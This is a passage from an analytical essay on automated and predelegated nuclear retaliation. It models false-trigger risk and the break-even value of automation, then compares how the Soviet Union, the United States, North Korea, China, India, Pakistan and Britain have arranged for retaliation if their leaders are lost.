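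| Alarm | Single report | Satellites and radars agree | Explosions and lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979, falling rocket | Possibly | No | No |
| November 1979, test data | Yes | No, if it reads the sensors directly | No |
| March 1980, Soviet training launch | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Yes | No, if it reads the sensors directly | No |
| September 1983, satellite error | Yes | No | No |
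| January 1995, research rocket | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is good protection against false alarms that originate in a computer. It is less useful when a real rocket has been launched, because a satellite and a radar can both detect the launch correctly while the computer misjudges the rocket's target.

A trigger that acts only after detecting explosions would not have responded to any of the six alarms. This is strong evidence that it is safer than a trigger that acts on warning. It is only weak evidence that the trigger is safe overall, because all six alarms were mistakes about missiles in flight, which it does not monitor. Its errors would come from explosion sensors and communication checks, and there is no comparable public record of how often those go wrong.

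The risk of accidental launch also depends on how the trigger detects explosions. On 3 June 1980, a trigger that relied on the Pentagon's screen would have counted 220 missiles as having landed, while seismic and radiation sensors with their own communication lines would have shown that nothing had exploded.

### When one event meets both conditions

Perimeter required both an explosion and the loss of all links to the General Staff's war room. The chance of a false trigger from such a pair is

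P(both) = P(false explosion report) × P(links lost, given that report)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensors wrongly report an explosion once in 100 years and that the links are down 1% of the time. If the two faults are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 years. But suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a single nuclear weapon explodes in the capital without being part of an enemy first strike. If half of such explosions would cut the links, they would meet both conditions once in 2,000 years, five times as often as the independent faults would.

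The weapon might belong to terrorists, a third country, or the state itself, if one of its own exploded by accident. Only the accident is a false trigger in the strict sense, because in the other cases a nuclear attack has taken place. But the retaliation would still hit a country that had not attacked. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) include a terrorist bomb as one of their two main sources of mistaken warning, alongside ordinary false alarms.

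Requiring several explosions before launch would reduce the danger of accidental launch. Kahn's imaginary device required five. But Blair warns that the first sign of an attack could be a single explosion that removes the top civilian and military leaders. Protecting against that kind of attack is the best reason to build an automated trigger, and a trigger that required several explosions would not respond to it.

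A surviving minister could spend days finding out whose weapon it was, but a trigger can use only the evidence that its designers chose.

Equipment faults can also meet both conditions. GAO notes that the NORAD computer that processed missile warnings also processed reports of nuclear explosions. Test data entered this computer in November 1979, and if the test scenario had included simulated explosions, it might have produced false reports of those too. The chip that failed in June 1980 was in the equipment that produced the line-check messages. If a trigger had relied on those messages to check whether headquarters had survived, the failed chip could have caused both a false attack warning and, by stopping the messages, a false loss of contact.

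Using different kinds of sensor helps because few events can falsely trigger all of them. A large earthquake could shake the seismic sensors and break the cables, but it would not produce the radiation of a nuclear explosion. But a real nuclear explosion produces all the expected signals whoever caused it, so adding sensors does not help identify who did.

### What a more certain decision adds

The probabilities in the following examples are invented to show how the parts of the retaliation chain affect one another. Suppose that 99% is the chance that the weapons survive, that the decision and the delivery of the order each have a 95% chance of success, and that the crews are certain to fire. The chance of retaliation is

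0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.89

If automation raises the chance of a decision to 99%, the result is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.93

Under the threshold model, this gain of about four percentage points would deter only an attacker whose expected benefit was between 89% and 93% of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The state could get the same gain by raising the chance that the order arrives from 95% to 99%, for instance with another transmitter, without adding the risk of an accidental automated launch.

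If h is the chance that people make the decision and a is the chance with automation, the gain is

P(weapons survive) × P(order arrives) × P(order is executed) × (a − h)

The gain from automating retaliation grows with the chance that the weapons survive, since a decision to fire is worth little without missiles. One might expect the opposite from the claim that submarines make automation unnecessary.

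Submarines also give people time, which can raise h. The examples below all assume a 99% chance that an automated system will order retaliation, and that any order has a 95% chance of arriving and is certain to be carried out if it does.

| Situation | Weapons survive | People decide | Gain from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed silos, little time to decide | 30% | 60% | 11 points |
| Hidden submarines, no preparation for the loss of leaders | 99% | 60% | 37 points |
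| Hidden submarines, with deputies who can use the time | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

Replacing the silos with submarines more than triples the value of automating the decision if the government changes nothing else. The value falls to two points only when deputies in several places can prove their authority and reach a transmitter. Survivable weapons therefore make automation unnecessary only if people use the extra time to ensure that a person can still decide whether to retaliate.

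If a state has good submarines but a poor command system, and its main problem is a fragile network, as Blair believes of the United States, it would need a stronger network before an automated decision to retaliate was worth much. The order would still have to travel over that network. If it had a 20% chance of arriving, the gain of 37 points would shrink to less than eight.

### What a small yearly risk becomes

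If f is the chance of a false trigger each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A chance of 0.1% a year becomes about 3% over 30 years. A chance of 1% a year becomes 26%.

There is no reliable value for f. Barrett and colleagues have built the most detailed public model of a related danger, an inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires back. They distinguish this from a launch that happens without any decision by leaders. Their model uses a fault tree, a method that engineers also apply to nuclear power plants, which divides a disaster into the events that must happen first. For ordinary false alarms in calm times, its main branch is roughly

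yearly rate of war = rate of serious false alarms × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders × chance that they launch

A second branch covers crises, and the model adds the two branches together. Because nobody knows the inputs exactly, Barrett and colleagues give each a range and run many simulations, which produce a range of yearly probabilities.

The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Barrett and colleagues take the rate of false alarms from American data for 1977 to 1983. They assume that Russian and American procedures are roughly equivalent, and that the systems have not changed in ways that would invalidate the model. Their main case, "Danger Calm", allows for a mistaken launch even when relations are good. In an alternative, "Safe Calm", leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, so calm periods add nothing to the estimated risk.

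The chance that leaders would launch is the model's weakest input, because the American record up to 1980 contains no missile attack conference. A precise calculation does not make this guess about presidents any more reliable. The model is still useful because it shows where automation would matter. Human leaders may doubt the warning or decide to rely on their second strike, but an automatic trigger will almost certainly launch once its conditions are met, so all the protection against an accidental launch has to be built into those conditions.

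The American conference counts suggest how strict those conditions would need to be. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. To keep its yearly risk at 0.1%, a trigger facing alarms at that rate could wrongly accept no more than about one in 2,700. This may be too pessimistic, since NORAD was having unusual trouble with a new computer system. But false events were still occurring in 1985 despite repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. GAO had already observed in 1981 that no system can cover every exception.

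A good operating record could not prove that the risk was low enough either. A system with a 9.5% chance of a false trigger each year would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 30 years without one. To rule out a yearly risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false trigger. They can test the parts much more often, but those tests do not cover every fault that several parts might share. Perimeter's apparent lack of accidents is even weaker evidence, because the system is supposed to be off most of the time.

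### The break-even rule

An automated system can prevent some wars and cause others. Let A₀ be the yearly chance of a nuclear attack without it, A₁ the chance with it, and F the yearly chance of a false trigger. H(attack) and H(false) stand for the harm done by the two kinds of war. Without automation, the expected harm each year is

A₀ × H(attack)

With automation, it is

A₁ × H(attack) + F × H(false)

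Automation lowers the expected harm only if

A₀ − A₁ > F × H(false) / H(attack)

If a war started by a false trigger would be as bad as one started by an attack, the system must reduce the yearly chance of attack by more than F, the yearly chance of a false trigger that it adds. Suppose F is 0.1%. If the chance of attack starts at 0.2%, automation has to cut it by more than half. If it starts at 0.05%, the system does more harm than good even if it prevents every attack. If the war started by a false trigger would be twice as bad, the chance of attack would have to fall by more than 0.2 percentage points.

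There is little reason to expect a war started by a false trigger to be smaller than one started by a real attack. The automated system would fire at a country whose forces were intact and whose submarines could retaliate, whereas an actual attacker might strike only a few targets. The survivable forces that deter a deliberate attack on that country therefore make an accidental one more dangerous for the side that launches it.

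The formula slightly favors automation because it assumes that an attack does the same harm with or without the system. Automatic retaliation would make the attacker's population more likely to die too. If the destruction of one country counts as 1 and that of both as 2, raising the chance of retaliation from 89% to 93% raises the expected harm of an attack from 1.89 to 1.93. If F is 0.1% and a false war destroys both countries, automation would have to reduce a 0.2% chance of attack to about 0.09% to avoid increasing the total expected harm.

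One accidental war would do damage comparable to that of the attack automation is meant to prevent, so preventing a single attack would not be enough to justify the system. This holds even if the probabilities are unknowable, because false triggers are at least as hard to estimate as prevented attacks. Under the rule, a supporter of automation has to show that some real attackers would strike without the system but hold back because of it, and that such attackers are more common than false triggers.

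An attacker that only automation would deter is easier to imagine if the victim's weapons or leaders are very exposed. Suppose automation would cut the yearly chance of attack on a state from 2% to 1%. The state could then tolerate a yearly false-trigger risk of almost 1%. But if its weapons would not survive a first strike, it would need a trigger that acts on warning. The state that would gain most from automation may therefore need the kind that would have launched on the false warning of November 1979.

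A state with submarines can use the safer trigger, but it gains less from doing so if its people can make the decision in time. It could also rely on deputies or sealed orders. These carry their own risks, such as an unauthorised launch, so a fair comparison would weigh the danger each option adds against the attacks it would prevent. Similarly, measures such as lowering the level of alert reduce the risk of inadvertent war in Barrett and colleagues' model, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wants to know how they affect the risk of deliberate war before recommending them.

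### Switching the system on only in a crisis

Leaving the system off in normal times greatly reduces its exposure to errors. If a false-trigger risk of 0.1% a year is spread evenly over the year, ten days of operation carry a risk of about 0.003%. But the system would be on during unusually dangerous days, and if a crisis made a false trigger 20 times as likely, the ten-day risk would be about 0.055%, more than half the risk of leaving it on all year in normal conditions.

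A crisis could easily make errors more likely. Leaders might be moving between bunkers and out of contact, and conventional attacks might cut cables or destroy radio stations. The two sides might also use a few nuclear weapons without intending an all-out war, and a trigger that detected explosions in the wrong place could turn a limited exchange into a full one. People also lower their standards of evidence. In Barrett and colleagues' model, both countries require warnings from both satellites and radars in calm times but accept a warning from only one kind of sensor during a crisis.

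The chance of attack also rises in a crisis, so the case for automation is strongest then. Suppose the chance of attack reaches 0.5% a day, while the chance of a false trigger is about 0.0055% a day. If a war started by a false trigger would be as bad as one started by an attack, the system would break even by preventing just over 1% of the attacks that would otherwise happen. In peacetime, with a 0.1% yearly chance of each, it would have to prevent all of them to break even.

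This favourable result depends on how the enemy reacts. If activation raises the chance of attack from 0.5% to 0.51% a day, that increase does more harm than the false triggers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), summarising a RAND paper by Anthony Barrett, recommends that the United States do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. The paper also suggests reducing the threat that American forces pose to Russia's second strike.

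An alert on one side can also prompt an alert on the other. In 1980, Brown's officials could not assure reporters that Soviet officers would not respond to an American alert with their own. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that the false alarms of that period could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. If two enemies both had automatic triggers switched on, a false launch by one would cause real explosions on the other's territory, and those would set off the second trigger.

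Leaders might also activate the system because of a false radar warning. That is safe if the explosion sensors share nothing with the radar. If data from both passes through the same computer, the fault that caused the false warning could also make the system fire.

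## Which states have delegated or automated retaliation

No public evidence shows that any state has put a fully automated retaliation system into service. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, and several other states have given people below the top leader authority or instructions to fire if that leader is lost. If secure forces make automation unnecessary, the states that have gone furthest in delegating or automating retaliation should be those with the least confidence in their second strike. Horowitz and colleagues proposed a version of this idea in 2019. Any test of it will be rough, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and most keep their launch procedures secret.

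### What the hypothesis predicts

Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears it could not retaliate without autonomous systems, the more attractive it will tend to find them. Besides automating the launch decision, an insecure state might automate its early warning or its choice of targets, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues expect a secure state such as the United States to decide that extra speed is not worth the risk of an accident.

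They allow for exceptions. A secure state might add automation to help people recognise false alarms, and a risk-tolerant government might automate because it expects an advantage in a crisis. They also note that a regime that fears a coup might automate so that a few trusted people can control the whole arsenal.

The hypothesis describes a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it. Stronger evidence against it would be several secure states automating, insecure states going for decades without automating, or states automating more as their forces became harder to destroy. Fear also has to be measured separately from automation, because if automation were the only sign that a government was afraid, no case could contradict the hypothesis.

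A government can fear for its second strike because an attack may destroy its weapons or because the order to fire them may never be sent. Horowitz and colleagues include both fears, while *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) stresses the loss of command. It describes systems like Perimeter as protection against a first strike that cripples command and communications before a country can respond. The historical cases look quite different depending on which fear one considers.

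### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea seems to fit the hypothesis well. It has a small arsenal, much stronger enemies close by, and no proven fleet of missile submarines. On 8 September 2022 it passed a law that reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un. But if a hostile attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

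This condition could be met even if Kim were alive and the attack were conventional. A conventional missile strike on a headquarters might be enough, and arguably so might a cyberattack. North Korea's launch would then be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, not a second strike.

Fear of decapitation is the obvious motive for North Korea's nuclear law. *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022) describes South Korea's "Kill Chain", a plan to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack seems imminent. Kim mentioned Kill Chain in his speech about the law.

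In North Korea's law, the word "automatically" can mean that nobody has to wait for a further order, so it does not show that the country has built a machine to retaliate. On that reading, retaliation is predelegated: people must still judge that the command system is in danger, send the order and fire the missiles, although the wording may leave them very little discretion. Until President Johnson changed them in 1968, American orders also called for a full nuclear response if the president was killed or missing, and officers would have carried them out.

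Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Smith that a technical "fail deadly" system seemed unlikely for the time being. He expected North Korea to rely on organisational steps, such as having a senior party official authorise the release of nuclear weapons by confirming that Kim had been killed. Evidence of an automated system might include a network of explosion sensors linked to a launch system, or a test like the Soviet one of 1984. There is no such public evidence for North Korea.

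Other parts of the law give reason to doubt that Kim has handed much authority to anyone. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, published by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), explains that the law gives him "monolithic command authority" and creates a state command organisation to help him decide on nuclear use. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* expects that organisation to have only a nominal role. But Kim's insistence on sole command is not evidence of an automated system, and the simplest reading of the automatic clause is still that it instructs subordinates. The same comparison warns that the clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. That risk exists whether officers or computers decide that the condition has been met.

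National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* suggests that North Korea may also treat weapons differently by range, with some delegation of short-range weapons to front-line units and an "automatic-style" command structure for longer-range ones.

### The 2026 constitution and the mistaken reports

North Korea revised its constitution on 23 March 2026, and South Korea's government released the text in May. The previous constitution gave Kim Jong Un command of all the armed forces but did not mention nuclear weapons separately. Article 89 of the revised text, as translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, which is Kim's post. Under the same article, he "may delegate" authority over nuclear use to a state nuclear command body.

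That May, many news reports combined the older nuclear policy law with a new constitutional article and said that the constitution also mandated an automatic strike. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a constitutional "dead hand". United24 Media's *North Korea adopts law mandating automatic nuclear strike*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the constitution now required the military to fire if Kim was killed, and the headline of Bulin's article made the same claim. But both Bulin and IBTimes UK attributed the clause itself to the nuclear policy law, and the sentence they quoted is almost the same as the one North Korea's state news agency published in 2022.

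In November 2026, North Korea published its revised constitution on its website Naenara. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that this was the first full text the country had released since the March revision. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirms that the text gives Kim nuclear command and the power to delegate it. The known differences from the May version concern the Cabinet and the special courts. The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) describes the Cabinet passages as additions, while Korea JoongAng Daily reports an omission, and neither mentions a change to Article 89.

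The English translation of North Korea's constitution contains no automatic-strike clause. It omits Articles 102 and 103, but these fall between the rules for the parliament and those for the State Affairs Commission, where a launch order would be out of place. The reports that claimed to have found such a clause in the constitution were quoting the country's nuclear forces law.

Article 89 permits Kim to delegate but does not require it. *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) says the chairman "should" delegate, although its own translation has "may". The difference is important because Kim could not delegate after his death. *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026) quotes a South Korean professor, Park Won-gon, who thinks a response could proceed automatically if Kim were unable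 to decide. Under Article 89, that would work only if Kim had already delegated the authority, and the command body would also need the practical means to use it.

38 North's *Quick Take* considers it highly probable that Article 89 changed nothing in practice. In its reading, North Korea was publicising existing plans for war or a decapitation strike, and the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. The Institute for the Study of War instead calls the article North Korea's first mention of delegation. That may be right about the wording, but 38 North has the better argument on substance, because a plan to retaliate after losing the leader makes little sense unless somebody else can order the retaliation.

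The revision came less than four weeks after the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader. The strike may have encouraged Kim to publicize his arrangements, but it cannot explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old.

Making North Korea's weapons harder to destroy may also have increased the pressure to delegate. The Institute for the Study of War points out that mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters and be unable to join a nuclear response. Kim may therefore have to give others more authority for his surviving missiles to be useful. 38 North's earlier study, *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), describes him as balancing the arsenal's effectiveness against his highly personal control.

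### China moves closer to launch on warning

There is no public evidence that China predelegated launch authority or built an automatic trigger, even though it spent decades with the kind of vulnerable nuclear force that should tempt a state to automate. Into the 1990s, it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the whole United States. They sat in silos, used liquid fuel and took hours to prepare, and China stored their warheads separately. It had no submarine that could reliably replace them. Its leaders kept control in the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces, and promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

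China's nuclear forces are now much larger and more varied. China has built more than 300 new silos, and the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into over 100 of them. It also has mobile missiles and submarines. The Pentagon says China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning.

China is preparing to respond faster as its arsenal becomes harder to destroy, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the hypothesis implies. The silos partly explain this. They make an enemy use more warheads, but they also give China fixed missiles that it may want to fire before they are hit. Technology may also explain it, because China could not launch on warning until it had satellites and radars good enough to detect an attack in time.

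Chinese leaders may also still feel insecure. Horowitz and colleagues cite research by Lora Saalman, which found that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about responding to a false one. They feared a sudden American strike that their sensors would not detect, and China was investing in AI to help its forces identify and respond to one. This supports the prediction about automated warning, but it does not show that China means to automate the launch decision. The research also dates from 2018, before most of the new silos existed.

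China can no longer store every warhead separately from its missiles, because a submarine on deterrent patrol has to carry its warheads on board. The crew may be able to fire them without authorization unless a lock prevents it or the crew lacks a required code.

### India and Pakistan

India has prepared for the loss of its leaders without automating retaliation. In January 2003 the government announced that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. In the same statement, it approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities". India has not published who is in these chains or what authority they would have. The phrase could cover a line of civilian successors, predelegation to military officers, or both.

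India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first makes it easier to keep people in control, because the government intends to wait for an attack. India has also traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, which gave further protection against unauthorised use. That separation is harder to maintain on submarines and with missiles sealed in canisters ready for launch.

Pakistan has stronger reasons to delegate. It has less territory in which to hide its forces, no nuclear-powered missile submarines, and a neighbour with stronger conventional forces. It has also developed a short-range missile, the Nasr, to deter Indian armoured attacks. If the launchers are near the front, Indian troops could overrun them or cut them off before an order arrives.

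Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs and in which the armed forces have great influence, controls all nuclear weapons, including the short-range Nasr missile. Some outside scholars suspect that commanders would receive more authority in a crisis. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created a military Commander of the National Strategic Command, but it did not publicly settle who could launch which weapons if a strike killed the country's leaders. The risk of theft and disloyal insiders also gives Pakistan a reason to keep tight control of its weapons, even if that makes retaliation less certain.

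There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has an automatic trigger, although both have shorter warning times and less secure forces than the United States. This counts only modestly against the hypothesis, because either country could have a secret arrangement. The American predelegation papers became public in 1998, about 40 years after Eisenhower approved the instructions, and outsiders learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

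### The states that had submarines and delegated anyway

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for the hypothesis. It built Perimeter although it already had missile submarines and expected enough weapons to survive an attack. Soviet leaders' fear of an American first strike could reconcile this case with the hypothesis. Former officials described that fear in interviews, which are evidence independent of Perimeter, so the argument is not circular. But Perimeter protected the order from Moscow, so it chiefly addressed the fear of losing command.

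Soviet leaders also used a computer to judge how much danger they were in. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a program the KGB developed to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in information that matched what their leaders already believed, so the results reinforced the fears that had led the Soviet Union to automate. Because fear and automation can increase each other, even a strong correlation between them would not show which came first.

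Russia's newer nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, fits the broader hypothesis better. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a response to American missile defences, which Russia feared could weaken its ability to retaliate. The torpedo is supposed to travel to its target without a crew, but Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. It automates delivery after someone has ordered an attack.

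The United States has been more cautious about uncrewed nuclear weapons. General Robin Rand, then in charge of its nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop". The hypothesis predicts such caution from a secure state. But the United States did automate part of its communications. From 1968, the Strategic Air Command had a system that could transmit a launch message even if the command centres were destroyed, provided a person had already activated it.

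American predelegation fits less well with the idea that secure weapons make advance instructions unnecessary, because it continued for about 30 years after missile submarines arrived. Britain has all its nuclear weapons on submarines and still relies on sealed letters of instruction.

### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France have said publicly that people will remain in control of their nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on nuclear use. Britain said the same year that it would ensure "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised "human control and involvement" in actions critical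 to decisions on nuclear use.

China came closest to a similar commitment in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it is narrower than the American promise. It covers only the decision, so a machine could still produce the warning on which the decision is based.

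The next administration can replace a posture review, so American law matters more. The defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 states a policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Supporters of the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose could still argue that it satisfies the statute, because the president would have chosen the responses in advance and human crews would probably still turn the keys. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on autonomous nuclear launch, but that Congress did not pass it.

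Russia has made no equivalent public promise. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but does not mention AI or rule out Perimeter. Some Russian politicians want the system to be feared. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during an argument on social media.

In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, urging nuclear states to keep such systems under human control. Well over a hundred countries voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The American vote does not prove that the United States wants to automate, since its policy already called for human control and a state can object to a resolution for other reasons.

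Outsiders cannot verify these governments' promises. Inspectors might recognise command rockets or a network of explosion sensors, but they could not easily tell whether a computer that recommends a response could also send the order, because the difference might be a few lines of secret code or one setting.

Keeping a person in the loop may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In 2003, during the Iraq War, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that the crews had the final say over firing both times but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. A president with six minutes to decide could defer to a machine in the same way without breaking the government's promise to keep a person in the loop.

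### How far the cases support the hypothesis

The table separates the security of the weapons from the security of the command. The entries on security are judgements, and the last column covers only what is publicly known.

| State and period | Would enough weapons survive? | Was the command exposed? | Arrangement for losing the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960s to about 1993 | Very probably | Yes | Predelegation to senior commanders |
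| Soviet Union, from about 1985 | Probably | Yes | Semi-automatic system |
| Britain | Probably, with one submarine at sea | Yes | Sealed orders |
| China, until the 1990s | Doubtful | Yes | None known |
| India | Uncertain | Yes | Alternate chains of command, details secret |
| Pakistan | Uncertain | Yes | Officially central control; some scholars suspect delegation in a crisis |
| North Korea | Uncertain, but improving | Yes | Predelegation in law, practice unknown |

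If insecurity means the fear of losing weapons, these cases give the hypothesis little support. The best-documented arrangements belong to states whose weapons were fairly secure, while China had the weakest force for decades and has no known arrangement. If insecurity means the fear of losing leaders and communications, the American, Soviet, British and North Korean cases all fit the hypothesis. But every state in the table had vulnerable leaders and communications, so that fear cannot explain why some delegated and others apparently did not.

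States may differ partly because delegation is most useful when weapons are likely to survive an attack but the order to launch them is unlikely to get through. A deputy with advance authority would have been of little use to China when its missiles needed hours of preparation and its warheads were stored separately. The Soviet Union had thousands of usable warheads but risked being unable to use them if Moscow was destroyed. North Korea is moving towards the Soviet position as it builds mobile missiles that can be fired quickly.

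Distrust of subordinates helps explain how a state arranges retaliation. The United States and Britain trusted officers with wide discretion, while the Soviet Union preferred machinery and a small crew in a bunker. Distrust may also have led China and Pakistan to keep authority at the centre and accept a weaker guarantee of retaliation. It gives Kim a reason to avoid real delegation, and possibly to want an automated system one day.

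With so few cases, even a perfect match between insecurity and automation would prove little. Suppose five of the nine nuclear states count as insecure. If insecurity had no influence on automation, there would still be a 56% chance that the only state known to have built a semi-automatic system was one of those five. The chance of a coincidence would fall below 5% only if at least four states had built such systems and all of them were insecure.
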